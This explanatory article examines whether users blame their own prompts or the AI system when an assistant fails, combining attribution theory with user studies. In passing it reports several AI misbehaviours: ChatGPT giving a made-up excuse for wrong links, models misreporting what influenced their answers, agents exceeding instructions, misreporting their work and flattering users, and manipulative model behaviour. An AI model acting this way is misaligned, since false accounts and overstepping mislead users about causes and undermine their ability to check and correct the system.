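# When users blame their own prompts for an AI assistant's failures

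## Why it is hard to tell what caused a bad answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue the text it receives. The user types a request in ordinary language and sometimes attaches files, which together make up the prompt. The user does not see other parts of the product, including instructions that the company adds to every request, default settings, and automated filters that look for dangerous material.

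Any of these parts can spoil an answer, and so can the prompt. The user has to guess which one did. Psychologists call a person's explanation of what caused an outcome an attribution, and they were studying attributions decades before chat assistants existed. The user's guess affects what they do next, whether that is rewording the request, checking the answer by hand or giving up on the product.

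### Two missing dates

Suppose the manager of a small firm uploads a long supply contract and types, "List every termination date in this contract." The assistant returns a neat table of seven dates, but the contract has nine. The manager notices only because she remembers one of the missing dates, and she finds the other while looking for it. The omissions could have at least six different causes.

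Her wording may have been unclear. "Termination date" could mean the day the agreement expires, the last day for giving notice, or the day one service ends while the rest continues. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which had language models extract terms from contracts, used separate fields for the end date, termination clause, termination notice window and renewal notice period. If the two missing dates were notice deadlines, the assistant may have answered a narrower question than she intended.

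The information may also have been missing from what the model was given. If the dates were in an amendment that the manager saved as a separate file, or on a scanned page that the software failed to read, no model could have listed them.

A third possibility is a limit of the model. Lincoln and colleagues gave five leading commercial models the same instructions and the same 24 public contracts, and compared the results with 508 items that lawyers had labelled. The models missed roughly 10 to 15% of those items. (The team works for Onit, whose own specialised model came top, and the scoring made no allowance for differing date formats, so a few of the misses may be correct answers with the date written differently.) In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models three times each over 510 contracts and found that the models overlooked between 4.5% and 18% of the clauses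 present. Newer models still make errors on long documents generally. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a test of reasoning over long texts, is 88.7%.

The manager's request is also hard for a model to answer well. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested models on 6,550 questions about long documents. As the documents grew, scores fell sharply when the relevant passages were far apart and held fairly steady when they were close together. In a contract they may be far apart, with one end date on the second page and another in a schedule at the back. The word "every" in the request adds to the difficulty. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid a single matching run of words in a very long list and asked models for either one match or all matches. The right answer was the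 same both times, but most models did much worse when asked for all matches, because they had to rule out everything else. Anthropic's Opus was the exception and improved.

The manager may have had an unlucky run. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word fragment from a set of scored candidates, usually with some deliberate randomness. Switching the randomness off does not make the output fully repeatable. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, the provider's machines process many users' requests in batches, and the batch affects the order in which they add up rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied words the model chooses, and everything after that word may then change too. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small models with identical prompts on supposedly deterministic settings. gpt-4o-mini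 produced distinct outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b about a tenth. Those figures count any change of wording, so we can't infer from them how often a date would be left out.

A safety measure might have interfered. Companies use safety classifiers, automated systems separate from the model that check requests or answers and can block them. The model can run without them, and OpenAI ran some hacking tests of its GPT-6 Astra model "without production safeguards". If the contract covered laboratory chemicals, a classifier could conceivably block a harmless passage (a false positive). For an ordinary supply contract, this is probably the least likely of the six explanations. The user would usually notice a refusal, in which the assistant declines all or part of the request, but not a silent redirect, in which the company passes the request to another model or weakens the answer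 without saying so.

Finally, something may have changed in the product layer, meaning the software, default settings and hidden instructions around the model. Even a trivial change there can affect the answers. Chat products commonly insert the current date into the hidden instructions. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. Between the best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics. No date was reliably good. Giving the model worked examples did not remove the effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made it larger. The difference from one day to the next will usually be much smaller, but the manager has no way of seeing it.

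The table of seven dates looks the same in all six cases. The manager can check two of them with a little effort, by rereading her request and looking at what she attached. She can expose random variation by sending the identical prompt several more times. She can only infer a model limit, from published tests or from repeated failure. She will learn of a safety measure or a product change only if the company tells her or somebody else finds out.

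A better prompt would fix the unclear wording and, because files are part of the prompt, the missing amendment. It might also work around a model limit if she asks about the contract one section at a time. It cannot restore an old default setting or guarantee good luck on the next run. Rewording might happen to avoid triggering a filter, but a user who is unaware of the filter won't know which words to change.

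### Weiner's three dimensions

Attribution theory sorts these causes by what they lead people to expect and do. In 1958, Fritz Heider, who founded the field, distinguished factors within the person from factors in the environment. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, set out two further distinctions, stability and controllability. Two causes in the environment can differ in stability. Someone may succeed in rowing across a lake because the lake is narrow, which will still be true tomorrow, or because the wind helped, which may not happen again. Two causes within the person can differ in controllability. Effort and tiredness both vary, but a person can choose only how hard to try.

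In studies that support Weiner's account, ordinary people rated or sorted causes, and their answers mostly produced the same three dimensions. The ratings overlap, though; for example, people tend to see a trait as both internal and stable. Weiner maintains in a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, that the dimensions and their links to emotion and expectation replicate.

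With the user as the person, the six causes fall out roughly like this:

| Cause | Internal or external | Stable or unstable | Can the user control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Internal | Unstable | Yes |
| Missing information | Internal if the user left out a file, external if the software failed to read it | Unstable | Usually, once the user notices |
| Limit of the model | External | Stable until a better model arrives | No, though splitting the task may help |
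| Random variation | External | Unstable | No |
| Safety measure | External | Fairly stable for the same material | No |
| Product-layer change | External | Stable for days or weeks, then different | No |

Only unclear wording is plainly internal, unstable and controllable, which makes it the one cause that invites an immediate second try.

Weiner's theory, however, is about causes as people perceive them, and people can perceive the same cause differently. One person thinks of luck as a passing accident, while another believes in being an unlucky person. The manager might say "I worded that badly" or "I'm no good with these tools". Both explanations are internal, but the first cause is unstable and hers to change, while the second is stable and feels largely beyond her control. By Weiner's expectancy principle, whether people expect to fail again depends on how stable they think the cause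 is, not on whether it is internal, so she is much more likely to expect another failure if she gives the second explanation.

### Kelley's covariation model

Weiner's scheme describes a cause after someone has settled on it. In 1967, Harold Kelley published a model of how people settle on one. He proposed that people reason a little like experimenters and look at what varies with the outcome. They draw on consensus (does the same thing happen to others?), consistency (does it happen again?) and distinctiveness (does it happen only with this task or object?).

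In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested the idea on Yale undergraduates. The students read sixteen short reports of other people's behaviour, such as John laughing at a comedian or George translating a sentence incorrectly. With each report, 64 students also got all three kinds of information, while 23 got the reports alone. In one pattern, hardly anyone else laughs at the comedian, but John laughs at nearly every comedian and has always laughed at this one. Students given this pattern attributed the behaviour to the person 86% of the time, compared with 24% for students given no extra information. When nearly everyone reacted as the person did, and the person always reacted that way to this thing and to no other, students attributed the behaviour to the thing 61% of the time, compared with 18%. Low consistency led students to attribute the behaviour more often to the particular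 circumstances. Consensus had the least influence on all three kinds of judgment.

Under this model, if other people get complete lists from the same contract and the manager's requests keep failing on all sorts of tasks, the trouble is probably in how she writes them. If everyone's lists from long contracts keep missing dates while her other requests go well, the task is probably too hard for the assistant. If the list is complete on Monday and incomplete on Tuesday, she should suspect chance or a change in the product.

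She has almost none of this evidence. She has no evidence of consensus because her chat is private and nobody else has asked about this contract. Her evidence of distinctiveness is doubtful too, because she can't spot an omission just by reading the answer. Last week's list of payment terms may have been just as incomplete, and she never checked it.

She can check consistency by asking again, but people tend to change the wording when they do, so a better second answer could come from the new wording or from chance. Suppose the assistant has an 88% chance of catching each date, which is within the range that Lincoln and colleagues measured, and that the misses are independent. The chance of catching all nine is then 0.88 to the ninth power, or about 32%. So after a failed first run, she has about a one in three chance of getting a complete list on the second, even if her new wording made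 no difference, and she would naturally credit the wording. Real misses are probably not independent, because some passages are harder than others, and if the model missed a date for that reason, it will probably miss it again. She can't tell from two runs which kind of miss she had. She would need to send both versions of the prompt many times.

Even a company with far more evidence than the manager, who has only one session, can struggle to tell what caused a bad answer. In spring 2026, three changes to the product layer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, made its work worse. One lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, which The Decoder dates from March 4 to April 7. Another added a hidden instruction to be less wordy, which lasted four days. The changes reached different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic found the early complaints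 hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own staff were mostly no help as a comparison group because they were using different versions of the software, InfoQ (2026) reports, and its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. The clearest outside evidence came from one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and showed that the tool had drifted from researching first towards editing first.

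Kelley's model does not explain where people get their candidate causes, a criticism that Lamb and Lalljee note. A user can weigh the evidence for and against "I phrased it badly" only because that idea has occurred to her. If she has never heard of a safety classifier or a default reasoning setting, comparing the evidence will not lead her to one. When McArthur's students had no evidence, they tended to blame the person. For four everyday events, including George's faulty translation, they blamed the person 35 times and the other thing involved three times. McArthur warned, however, that judgments about other people might not carry over to judgments about oneself.

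The manager could ask the assistant what went wrong, but she couldn't rely on its explanation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models correctly report which outside information influenced their answers, and no leading model did so across all the kinds of information tested. When the researchers planted an answer key in the hidden instructions, GPT-5 never reported its influence in the eight cases where the key had swayed the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was accurate about the answer key but reported only 8% of the suggestions that had influenced it. Most of the models also reported that a neutral note had influenced their answers, whether or not it had.

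### Misattribution in both directions

Misattribution means identifying the wrong cause. The user may blame herself, usually her prompt, for a failure that rewording could not have prevented, or she may blame the system for her own mistake, such as leaving out the amendment. An article on software design in UX Magazine calls these self-blame and software-blame, and says people can be driven to blame the software even when the mistake was theirs.

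When the manager wrongly blames her prompt, she wastes time rewording a sentence that was already fine. The false lesson does more harm. If a reworded request happens to return all nine dates, she may conclude that she has found the right formula and stop checking, and on the next contract a missed notice deadline could commit the firm to another year. Meanwhile, the AI company gets no complaint about a fault that only it can fix. Self-blame also affects whether people keep trying. Weiner cites research on people soliciting blood donations, who kept at it longer after a rejection when they blamed poor strategy or too little effort than when they blamed an inability to persuade. Blaming one's strategy keeps a person trying, which helps if the strategy is at fault but wastes effort if the model cannot do the task. If the self-blame turns into "I'm no good at this", she may stop trying even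 where trying would work, a pattern that psychologists call learned helplessness.

Wrongly blaming the system causes a different kind of harm. A study by Folkes, which Weiner also cites, found that consumers who blamed a product's failure on something lasting, such as a bad company, expected to be dissatisfied again and wanted their money back. Those who blamed a bad shipment were content with a replacement. A manager who decides that the assistant cannot read contracts may drop a tool that would have worked well for her. She will also keep leaving out the amendment, so the next product will miss the same two dates.

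A bad answer can also have more than one cause. Perhaps one of the two missing dates was in the amendment, which the manager forgot to attach, and the model overlooked the other. When the manager attaches the amendment, the list grows from seven dates to eight, and the improvement makes it look as though the prompt was the only problem, even though one date is still missing.

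## Whom users blame when an assistant fails

Some people who get a bad answer from an assistant blame themselves, some blame the assistant or the company behind it, and some can't decide. Studies of this disagree partly because researchers asked different questions. One person can give three different answers to "What caused this?", "Who is at fault?" and "What will you do differently?" The manager with the incomplete list of termination dates could say, without contradicting herself, that the model overlooked two dates, that it would have been her fault if the firm had relied on the table, and that she will write a longer prompt next time.

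### The menu option that did not exist

The most detailed account of self-blame comes from an early study, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), which observed 16 people using OpenAI's GPT-4 to get help with Microsoft PowerPoint and Excel. None of them was an AI expert, and nine used the two programs only occasionally. Each person did four tasks, such as building an animated project timeline in PowerPoint or using linear regression in Excel to predict sales from income. They used a plain version of ChatGPT for two of the tasks and SoftAIBot, which the researchers had built on the same model, for the other two. SoftAIBot retrieved passages from the software's documentation before answering and displayed tips for a better prompt after every message.

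No participant finished any of the four tasks, which had to fit into a session of about an hour along with questionnaires and an interview. On average, participants completed 35% of the PowerPoint work with ChatGPT and 45% with SoftAIBot. For Excel, the averages were 40% and 55%. The researchers gave ChatGPT's PowerPoint help an average accuracy score of 37.5%, and SoftAIBot's 64.4%. Participants were more generous. Eight of the 16 thought ChatGPT's PowerPoint help was accurate and 12 thought SoftAIBot's was, but the difference was not statistically significant.

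One participant, P15, wanted a shape to zigzag down the slide and back up. ChatGPT's instructions included a "Zigzag" menu option, which PowerPoint does not have. P15 searched for it and wondered why the whole burden of finding it had fallen on the user. Ten of the 16 participants struggled to match wrong instructions to the menus in front of them. Only three recognised that a language model's answers are not always factual. P15 asked how an AI could be wrong, and resolved to "doubt myself before doubting AI".

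Much of this self-blame had little to do with prompts. One participant thought the instructions were probably correct and that a regular Excel user could have followed them. Another, who had described the desired movement with words like "flip" and "move", could not tell whether to blame the prompt, the computer or the answer. Eleven people struggled to express what they wanted in the software's vocabulary, but few said in the questionnaires that prompting was difficult, and only five used SoftAIBot's prompt tips. The more common worry seems to have been that they didn't know PowerPoint well enough.

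Some participants did look for a cause outside themselves. Six suspected that the instructions were for a different version of the software, and nine came to doubt the plain ChatGPT. Khurana and colleagues did not count how many people blamed themselves, so their study shows that people react this way but not how often. The self-blame was not always mistaken. Two participants broke a task into steps, asked SoftAIBot about one step at a time and got the instructions they needed. The others could therefore have prompted better, although no prompt could have added the missing Zigzag option to the menu.

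GPT-4 is long out of date, and some newer assistants can operate office software themselves, so these failure rates are a poor guide to the products of late 2026. The participants' reasoning is probably less dated. Fourteen of the 16 assumed that SoftAIBot was correct because its answers were well formatted, and newer models' answers look at least as polished. Users who see professional-looking instructions they can't judge are likely to doubt their own competence instead.

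### Being at fault and being the cause

A much larger survey seems to support this. Biswas, Omogbai Oluwaseun and Murray (2025), in *My Fault, Not the Machine's*, asked 630 users of generative AI who was at fault for errors in AI-assisted work, and 66.4% primarily blamed themselves.

Researchers at the University of Sunderland asked who is accountable for the work, which is a separate question from what made it go wrong. If a lawyer files a brief citing a court case that a chatbot invented, the lawyer is at fault, and the judge will not care why the chatbot invented it. The lawyer can fully accept this and still correctly believe that the model caused the error.

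The respondents' other answers fit this reading. On five-point scales, they reported often evaluating the AI's output critically (an average of 3.65) and editing it significantly (3.53), and less often accepting it unchanged (2.54). People who work like this see themselves as editors, and an editor who lets a mistake through is at fault even if a contributor made it. Biswas and colleagues conclude that companies should shift user training away from writing prompts and towards verifying answers. Some of the 66.4% may have meant that they should have checked the output, so the figure doesn't show how many users blame their prompts.

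Answers also varied with occupation. The association was statistically reliable, though weak for a sample of this size. We would expect this pattern if people were answering from the norms of their profession, since rules about who is responsible for a piece of work differ between jobs. But people in different jobs also use the AI for different tasks, so this is only weak evidence that professional norms shaped their answers.

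Users who blame themselves for not checking an answer will check the next one, which helps whatever caused the failure, but those who blame their wording may only reword the prompt.

### Evidence that people blame the machine

Psychologists call the opposite habit self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for one's successes and blame something else for one's failures. A computer is easy to blame because it can't be offended. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) recounts an interview in which Kim Kardashian, who is studying for a law degree, said that ChatGPT had made her fail tests and that she yells at it afterwards. ChatGPT's answers may well have been wrong, but her explanation leaves out her decision to rely on them.

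In the 1990s, Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass studied whether people use computers as scapegoats. Moon's later *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) reports that people who had confided in a computer were less inclined to blame it. This may be relevant to today's assistants, since many people confide a great deal in them. Based on this line of research, Jia, Wu and Sundar predict in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* that people who work with a machine will attribute more responsibility to the machine, and less to themselves, when the work goes badly.

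*An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* describes an experiment with current and potential users of Microsoft's interface agents, an earlier kind of on-screen helper. Whom participants credited or blamed depended on the kind of support the agent gave. They did not consistently credit themselves for good results and blame the agent for bad ones.

People may blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind. *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (Scimex) describes an experiment in which participants read about real cases of harm involving AI, such as software that automatically gave photographs racist labels. For some participants, the researcher made the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants who perceived a more human-like mind tended to blame the AI more, and when they had to divide the blame among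 several parties, they tended to give less of it to the company. However, the participants were onlookers, and they could blame only the AI, its programmer, the company or the government, not the user.

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) included the user among the parties that participants could blame. Across two experiments, 911 people sorted photographs of mushrooms into those they would pick and those they would leave, with advice from an AI app. They then imagined that they had followed a wrong recommendation and given a friend a poisonous mushroom, and rated how much blame each party deserved on separate seven-point scales.

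In the first experiment, participants who had seen the app's verdicts without any explanation gave themselves an average blame rating of 5.34 and the AI 4.15. In the second, participants blamed themselves and the AI about equally, the developers less, and the poisoned friend least. Their ratings for themselves and the AI were uncorrelated, whereas if people were using the AI as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. People who blamed the AI heavily also tended to blame its developers heavily.

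This last result looks like the reverse of the one Scimex reports, in which a more human-like AI drew blame away from the company. The way the researchers asked about blame may explain the difference. When people have to divide a fixed amount of blame, giving more to one party leaves less for the others, but many people blame everyone when they can rate each party separately. The Sunderland survey has a similar limitation, because a respondent who accepts being "primarily" at fault may think the AI company is nearly as much to blame. The mushroom poisoning was also imaginary, and people may accept blame more readily for a friend's imagined illness than for a real one.

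Self-serving bias also predicts that people will take credit for successes, and *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) argues that users of language models do this. The fallacy is treating work done with a model's help as evidence of one's own unaided ability. For example, someone who has used a model to write a fluent letter in Spanish may conclude that their Spanish is good. The paper argues that the products encourage this mistake because their answers read like the work of a skilled person and arrive at once, and users cannot see how the model produced them. It adds that after several rounds of requests and revisions, it is hard to tell who contributed what.

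Kim and colleagues, who work at a company called ddai, base this argument on general observations of programming, hiring and other work rather than an experiment, and they propose hypotheses for others to test. If they are right, the fallacy would not rule out self-blame. A user who can't see what the model contributed could take too much credit when things go well, which is self-serving, but could also take too much blame when they go badly.

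### Beginners and voice users

One might expect beginners to blame themselves most. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 students at three American institutions who had taken one introductory programming course. The students used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which the researchers introduced as Charlie. Each student saw examples of what eight small programs should do and described each program in English. Codex wrote code from each description, and the system tested it automatically. Only 24% of attempts succeeded, but by their last attempt students had solved 57% of the problems.

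Afterwards, the researchers asked the students about problems "working with Charlie". Ninety-one mentioned that Charlie didn't understand them, 59 mentioned faults in the generated code, and 41 mentioned their own struggles, such as not understanding the problem or the code. (Students could mention more than one.) Twenty-three said that Charlie had failed to understand a good description. These beginners complained about the model more often than about themselves, but the wording of the question invited complaints about Charlie.

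They also had better evidence than the PowerPoint users. An automatic test showed them that the code was wrong, and they had enough training to know roughly what correct code would look like. Students resubmitted an unchanged prompt 107 times, and in 86 of those cases Codex returned a substantially different program. Seventy-two students edited a prompt and got the same wrong program again. In the terms of Kelley's covariation model, these students could see that the outcome did not consistently covary with the prompt.

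Even so, the students who succeeded less often reported more stress and insecurity. The correlation was modest, and it does not show what they thought caused their failures, because a person can be sure that the machine is at fault and still feel stupid.

The same split is clearer in studies of voice assistants. These studies look at speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text, and researchers already know a good deal about why it fails. In an earlier test of systems from five large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, error rates were up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. Speakers who blame their own diction are therefore often wrong about the cause.

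Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users keep a diary of their voice technology use for two weeks. The researchers chose only people who had already said that errors happened because of the way they spoke. Yet most participants, when asked, attributed the errors to the technology. Nine said that its makers had not designed it for accents or slang, and only five said that they had spoken badly or too fast. Some participants had evidently taken "the way I speak" to mean a defect in their speech, while others had taken it to mean a defect in a product that could not handle their speech.

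Of the 30 users, 28 changed how they spoke to the device, whatever they believed had caused the failures. One man who blamed the technology still adapted to it, finding that it usually worked if he spoke very clearly and left out slang.

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) collected questionnaires and written accounts from 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Participants recognised that companies had not designed the systems for people like them, but often took the failures as a sign of personal inadequacy anyway. Users may therefore feel at fault even when they correctly attribute a failure to the system's design.

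A person's dialect is part of who they are, so a failure that seems to be about their speech can hurt more than one that seems to be about the wording of a prompt. But people who share a dialect can compare experiences, which someone using a chat assistant alone can't do, and many participants in both studies knew that the systems failed others like them.

### What has changed with newer assistants

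Nobody seems to have repeated the PowerPoint and Excel experiment with a 2026 model, but more recent studies suggest that users now have more possible explanations for an assistant's failure.

In August 2025, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). About half of them read a short description of somebody using Waso and said what could go wrong. They mentioned hallucination, the invention of false information, in 26.7% of the answers and other kinds of poor output in 27.8%. A few blamed the user. The researchers' original list of failures, which came from experts, did not include bad prompts, and they added "erroneous prompting" because participants brought it up. When asked for their general opinions of AI, 10.5% of participants said that the results depend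 on the developers, the users or the situation.

In the earlier experiment, only three of 16 people recognised that the model might be making things up. By 2025, this was one of the first things that came to mind. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues asked people to think of failures, while the PowerPoint users had to suspect one during a task. The 2025 sample also used AI more than the public does. Still, many more people now seem to know that hallucination is a possible cause.

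For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks for the user, in July and August 2026. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure, such as an agent doing more than it was asked or misreporting what it had done, and described how they would respond or had responded. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies described.

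The participants' own accounts suggest that this was not self-blame, though it could pass for it. One participant threw away an agent's unwanted changes, redid the repair by hand, wrote explicit limits into later instructions and stopped trusting the agent's summaries of its own work. The agent had overstepped, and the instructions were one of the things the user could change, so adding limits to them was not an admission of a bad prompt. Users of agents can also restrict what the agent may do without permission, and participants often proposed this when an agent had exceeded its authority. Most people in an ordinary chat have no such setting and can only write another message.

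Studies of blame that rely on memory can cover only the failures that people noticed and remembered. Before showing participants the scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked for an example of a failure from their own experience, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or positivity, but when the researchers described it, 13 of the 16 people they asked said they had encountered it.

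### What users hear from assistants and from other people

Many assistants apologise when a user complains. Erdal searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for exchanges in which users recognised an error and pursued it over several messages, then closely analysed excerpts from six of them. In one, a user asked for the web page with a laptop's drivers, received one wrong link after another, and finally complained of having to find the page alone. ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link "may have changed since I last checked".

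The model had never checked the link; it had generated a plausible address and then a plausible excuse for the failure. A user who believed the excuse would think the manufacturer's website had a temporary problem and might reasonably ask again the next day. An assistant can therefore accept blame in an apology while giving the wrong cause.

Erdal calls this "performative accountability" and argues that the chatbot's replies mirror the way the user has framed the problem. If the user treats the error as misconduct, the reply reads like a confession. If Erdal is right, a user who writes "sorry, I probably worded that badly" will tend to get a reply that agrees, although Erdal did not test this. Erdal searched for conversations in which users held the chatbot to account, so they don't show how many other users quietly blamed themselves.

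Asking a user to rephrase goes further than apologizing, because it attributes the failure to the prompt. SoftAIBot's constant prompt tips similarly implied that the user's wording was at fault. They appeared after every message, whether or not the wording had caused a problem, and would have appeared even after a request that led the assistant to invent a menu option. Most participants ignored the tips, and the researchers did not measure whether they made anyone more likely to blame their own wording.

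Other people can be harsher on the user than the software is. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly towards the person using it, and in every scenario some of them blamed that person. Some blamed the programmer instead. Participants who knew more about AI often blamed poor prompting, and one complained that the user "did not give clear parameters". McArthur's students had been just as ready to blame the person when judging other people's behaviour. An onlooker sees the prompt and the bad answer, and can easily think of a better prompt without having to test it.

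The online shorthand for this judgment is "skill issue", a phrase from video gaming that blames the player for a loss. *Hallucination as a User Error*, a 2025 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, predicts that people will come to see hallucinations as the fault of a user who should have picked a better model, written a better prompt or known not to give a model that task. The blogger had co-written a paper showing that language models still invented academic references when they could search the web. A reader objected that the paper had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader almost never used because it was not good enough. The blogger based the prediction on reactions like this one.

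Two of those three supposed mistakes have nothing to do with wording. A user who picks a weak model, or asks for references from a model that can't reliably supply them, has made a real mistake, but a better prompt may not fix it. "Skill issue" covers all three, and a beginner who hears it will probably think first of the prompt, which is the part they wrote. The post is a prediction based on a handful of comments from heavy users, so it doesn't show that ordinary users have adopted the idea.

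### When self-blame is likely

The mushroom experiments and the PowerPoint study seem to disagree about who blames themselves because their participants blamed themselves for different things. In the second mushroom experiment, people blamed themselves for missing a wrong classification, and did so more if they thought they could have recognised it. In the PowerPoint study, people who could not recognise a wrong instruction blamed themselves for failing to follow what they thought was good advice.

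An experienced and accountable user is therefore likely to say "I should have checked". Most of the Sunderland respondents seem to fit this description, as does a manager who knows her contracts. This kind of self-blame is often fair. A novice who cannot check is more likely to say "I'm not good enough at this". That is most misleading when the answer is wrong, because the novice then mistakes the assistant's error for their own incompetence. Novices are less likely to react this way when there is a clear sign of failure. The programming students had no more experience with AI than many of the PowerPoint users, but they could see from a test that the code was wrong.

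Uncertainty about the cause of a failure probably adds to self-blame. Liang and Wassink draw on research by Bhattacharyya and Berdahl into the ways colleagues overlook women of colour at work. The women tended to feel shame and blame themselves when it was ambiguous whether a slight had taken place, and to be angry with the people responsible when it was less ambiguous. A bad answer from an assistant is usually closer to the ambiguous case, because the user can't see what went wrong.

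Uncertainty can also lead people to blame nobody. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by language models, one participant felt that something was wrong but did not know whom to blame. Another wondered if it was only a technical problem, and a few held no one responsible. Those participants were judging behaviour that seemed to come from the model, whereas someone who has just written a prompt may find it easier to blame the prompt.

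Users seem most likely to blame their wording in particular when the prompt is the only thing they can change, when they keep getting advice about prompts from the product or other people, and when they cannot find out whether the same request works for others. This is a reasonable inference from the studies, but none of them measured how often users blamed their wording for a failure that better wording could not have prevented. The PowerPoint study came closest, but it had 16 participants and used an assistant that has since been replaced several times.

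## How much of a failure the prompt can explain

Users who blame their prompts are sometimes right. Researchers have measured how much prompts matter by changing the request on the same model and by giving the same request to different models.

### The image-matching experiment

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2023 experiment with 1,893 online participants. The researchers showed each participant a picture and asked them to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus a bonus of $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to the newer DALL-E 3, or to DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote their prompts, and did not tell them about the rewriting.

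To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it. A neural network converted each of these images and the target image into a list of numbers, and the score was the average similarity between the ten lists and the target's, with 1 for a perfect match. Averaging kept one lucky image from making a prompt look good.

DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, and their prompts were 24% longer. To isolate the model's effect, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The same prompts scored 0.0084 higher, 51% of the gain. Nearly all the rest, 0.0079, came from differences between those prompts and the ones people wrote while using DALL-E 3. In *Study*, MIT Sloan's article about the experiment, David Holtz, one of the researchers, says the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

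This is good evidence that prompts matter, because participants were randomly assigned to models and adapted within one session, without training. But the two causes together produced only a small gain, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimate of the prompts' contribution is also rough, with a plausible range of about 0.001 to 0.015 based on the reported p-value of 0.024. The experiment measured the improvement from one model to another, so it doesn't show that half of all bad pictures were the user's fault. Both models are now old, and they generate pictures, so the results may not apply to a chat assistant that answers questions about contracts.

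The group whose prompts were automatically rewritten did worse than the other DALL-E 3 users. GPT-4 rewrote their prompts before the image model received them, as happened by default for software developers using DALL-E 3. This group still scored higher than the DALL-E 2 users, but only by 0.0069. Jahani and colleagues report that rewriting erased 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2 (with a margin of error from 40% to 76%), which lowered the score by less than 0.01. MIT Sloan's article describes this as a 58% drop in performance relative to plain DALL-E 3, which makes the harm sound far larger than it was.

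GPT-4 often added details to prompts or shifted their meaning, which is unhelpful when the goal is to match a particular picture. It might do less harm to someone who just wants an attractive image. These participants did not know GPT-4 was doing this, which matters for attribution. When someone carefully changed a phrase to fix a disappointing picture, GPT-4 would then edit the prompt again.

### Missing facts and poor phrasing

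People can improve a prompt by phrasing the same facts better or by adding missing facts. Jahani and colleagues did not test which kind of change helped their participants. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Substance Beats Style*, using 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in the Codex experiment described by Nguyen and colleagues. Those beginning programmers had seen their own wording as a major obstacle.

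To test the effect of wording, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced the students' terms for 12 programming concepts with other terms that students used, such as "whole number" for "integer". They left the rest of each prompt alone, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 write code from it, and compared how often the code passed the tests. Most replacements made little or no difference. Some lowered the pass rate, in a few cases probably because the new word means something else in programming. For example, a "set" is a different type of data from a "list", and "print" is a different operation from "return". Replacing a student's odd term with the standard one did not reliably improve the pass rate.

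To test how much a prompt's content mattered, experts listed the facts, or "clues", that successful prompts for each problem tended to contain. In one problem, the program had to add up a grocery bill with tax. A student explained the arithmetic correctly, but the code failed some tests because the answer had to have two decimal places. The student added a sentence about rounding, and the next program passed. Across the problems studied, students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

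Many students did not work out what was missing. Some got into cycles, editing the prompt and getting back a wrong result they had already seen. Three quarters of the edits in these cycles only rephrased existing clues or changed their level of detail, and about half of those changed only the wording. Yet 90% of the edits in cycles involved missing clues. Students who got into a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who did not. Of the 44 attempts that broke out of a cycle, 33 did so with a new clue or more detail about an old one.

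These students were right to suspect their prompts, but they often looked at the wrong part. Users who think "I worded that badly" look for better words, while those who think "I left something out" go back to the task. Both groups are blaming themselves, for causes that are internal, unstable and controllable in Weiner's scheme, but the second explanation was much more useful in this experiment.

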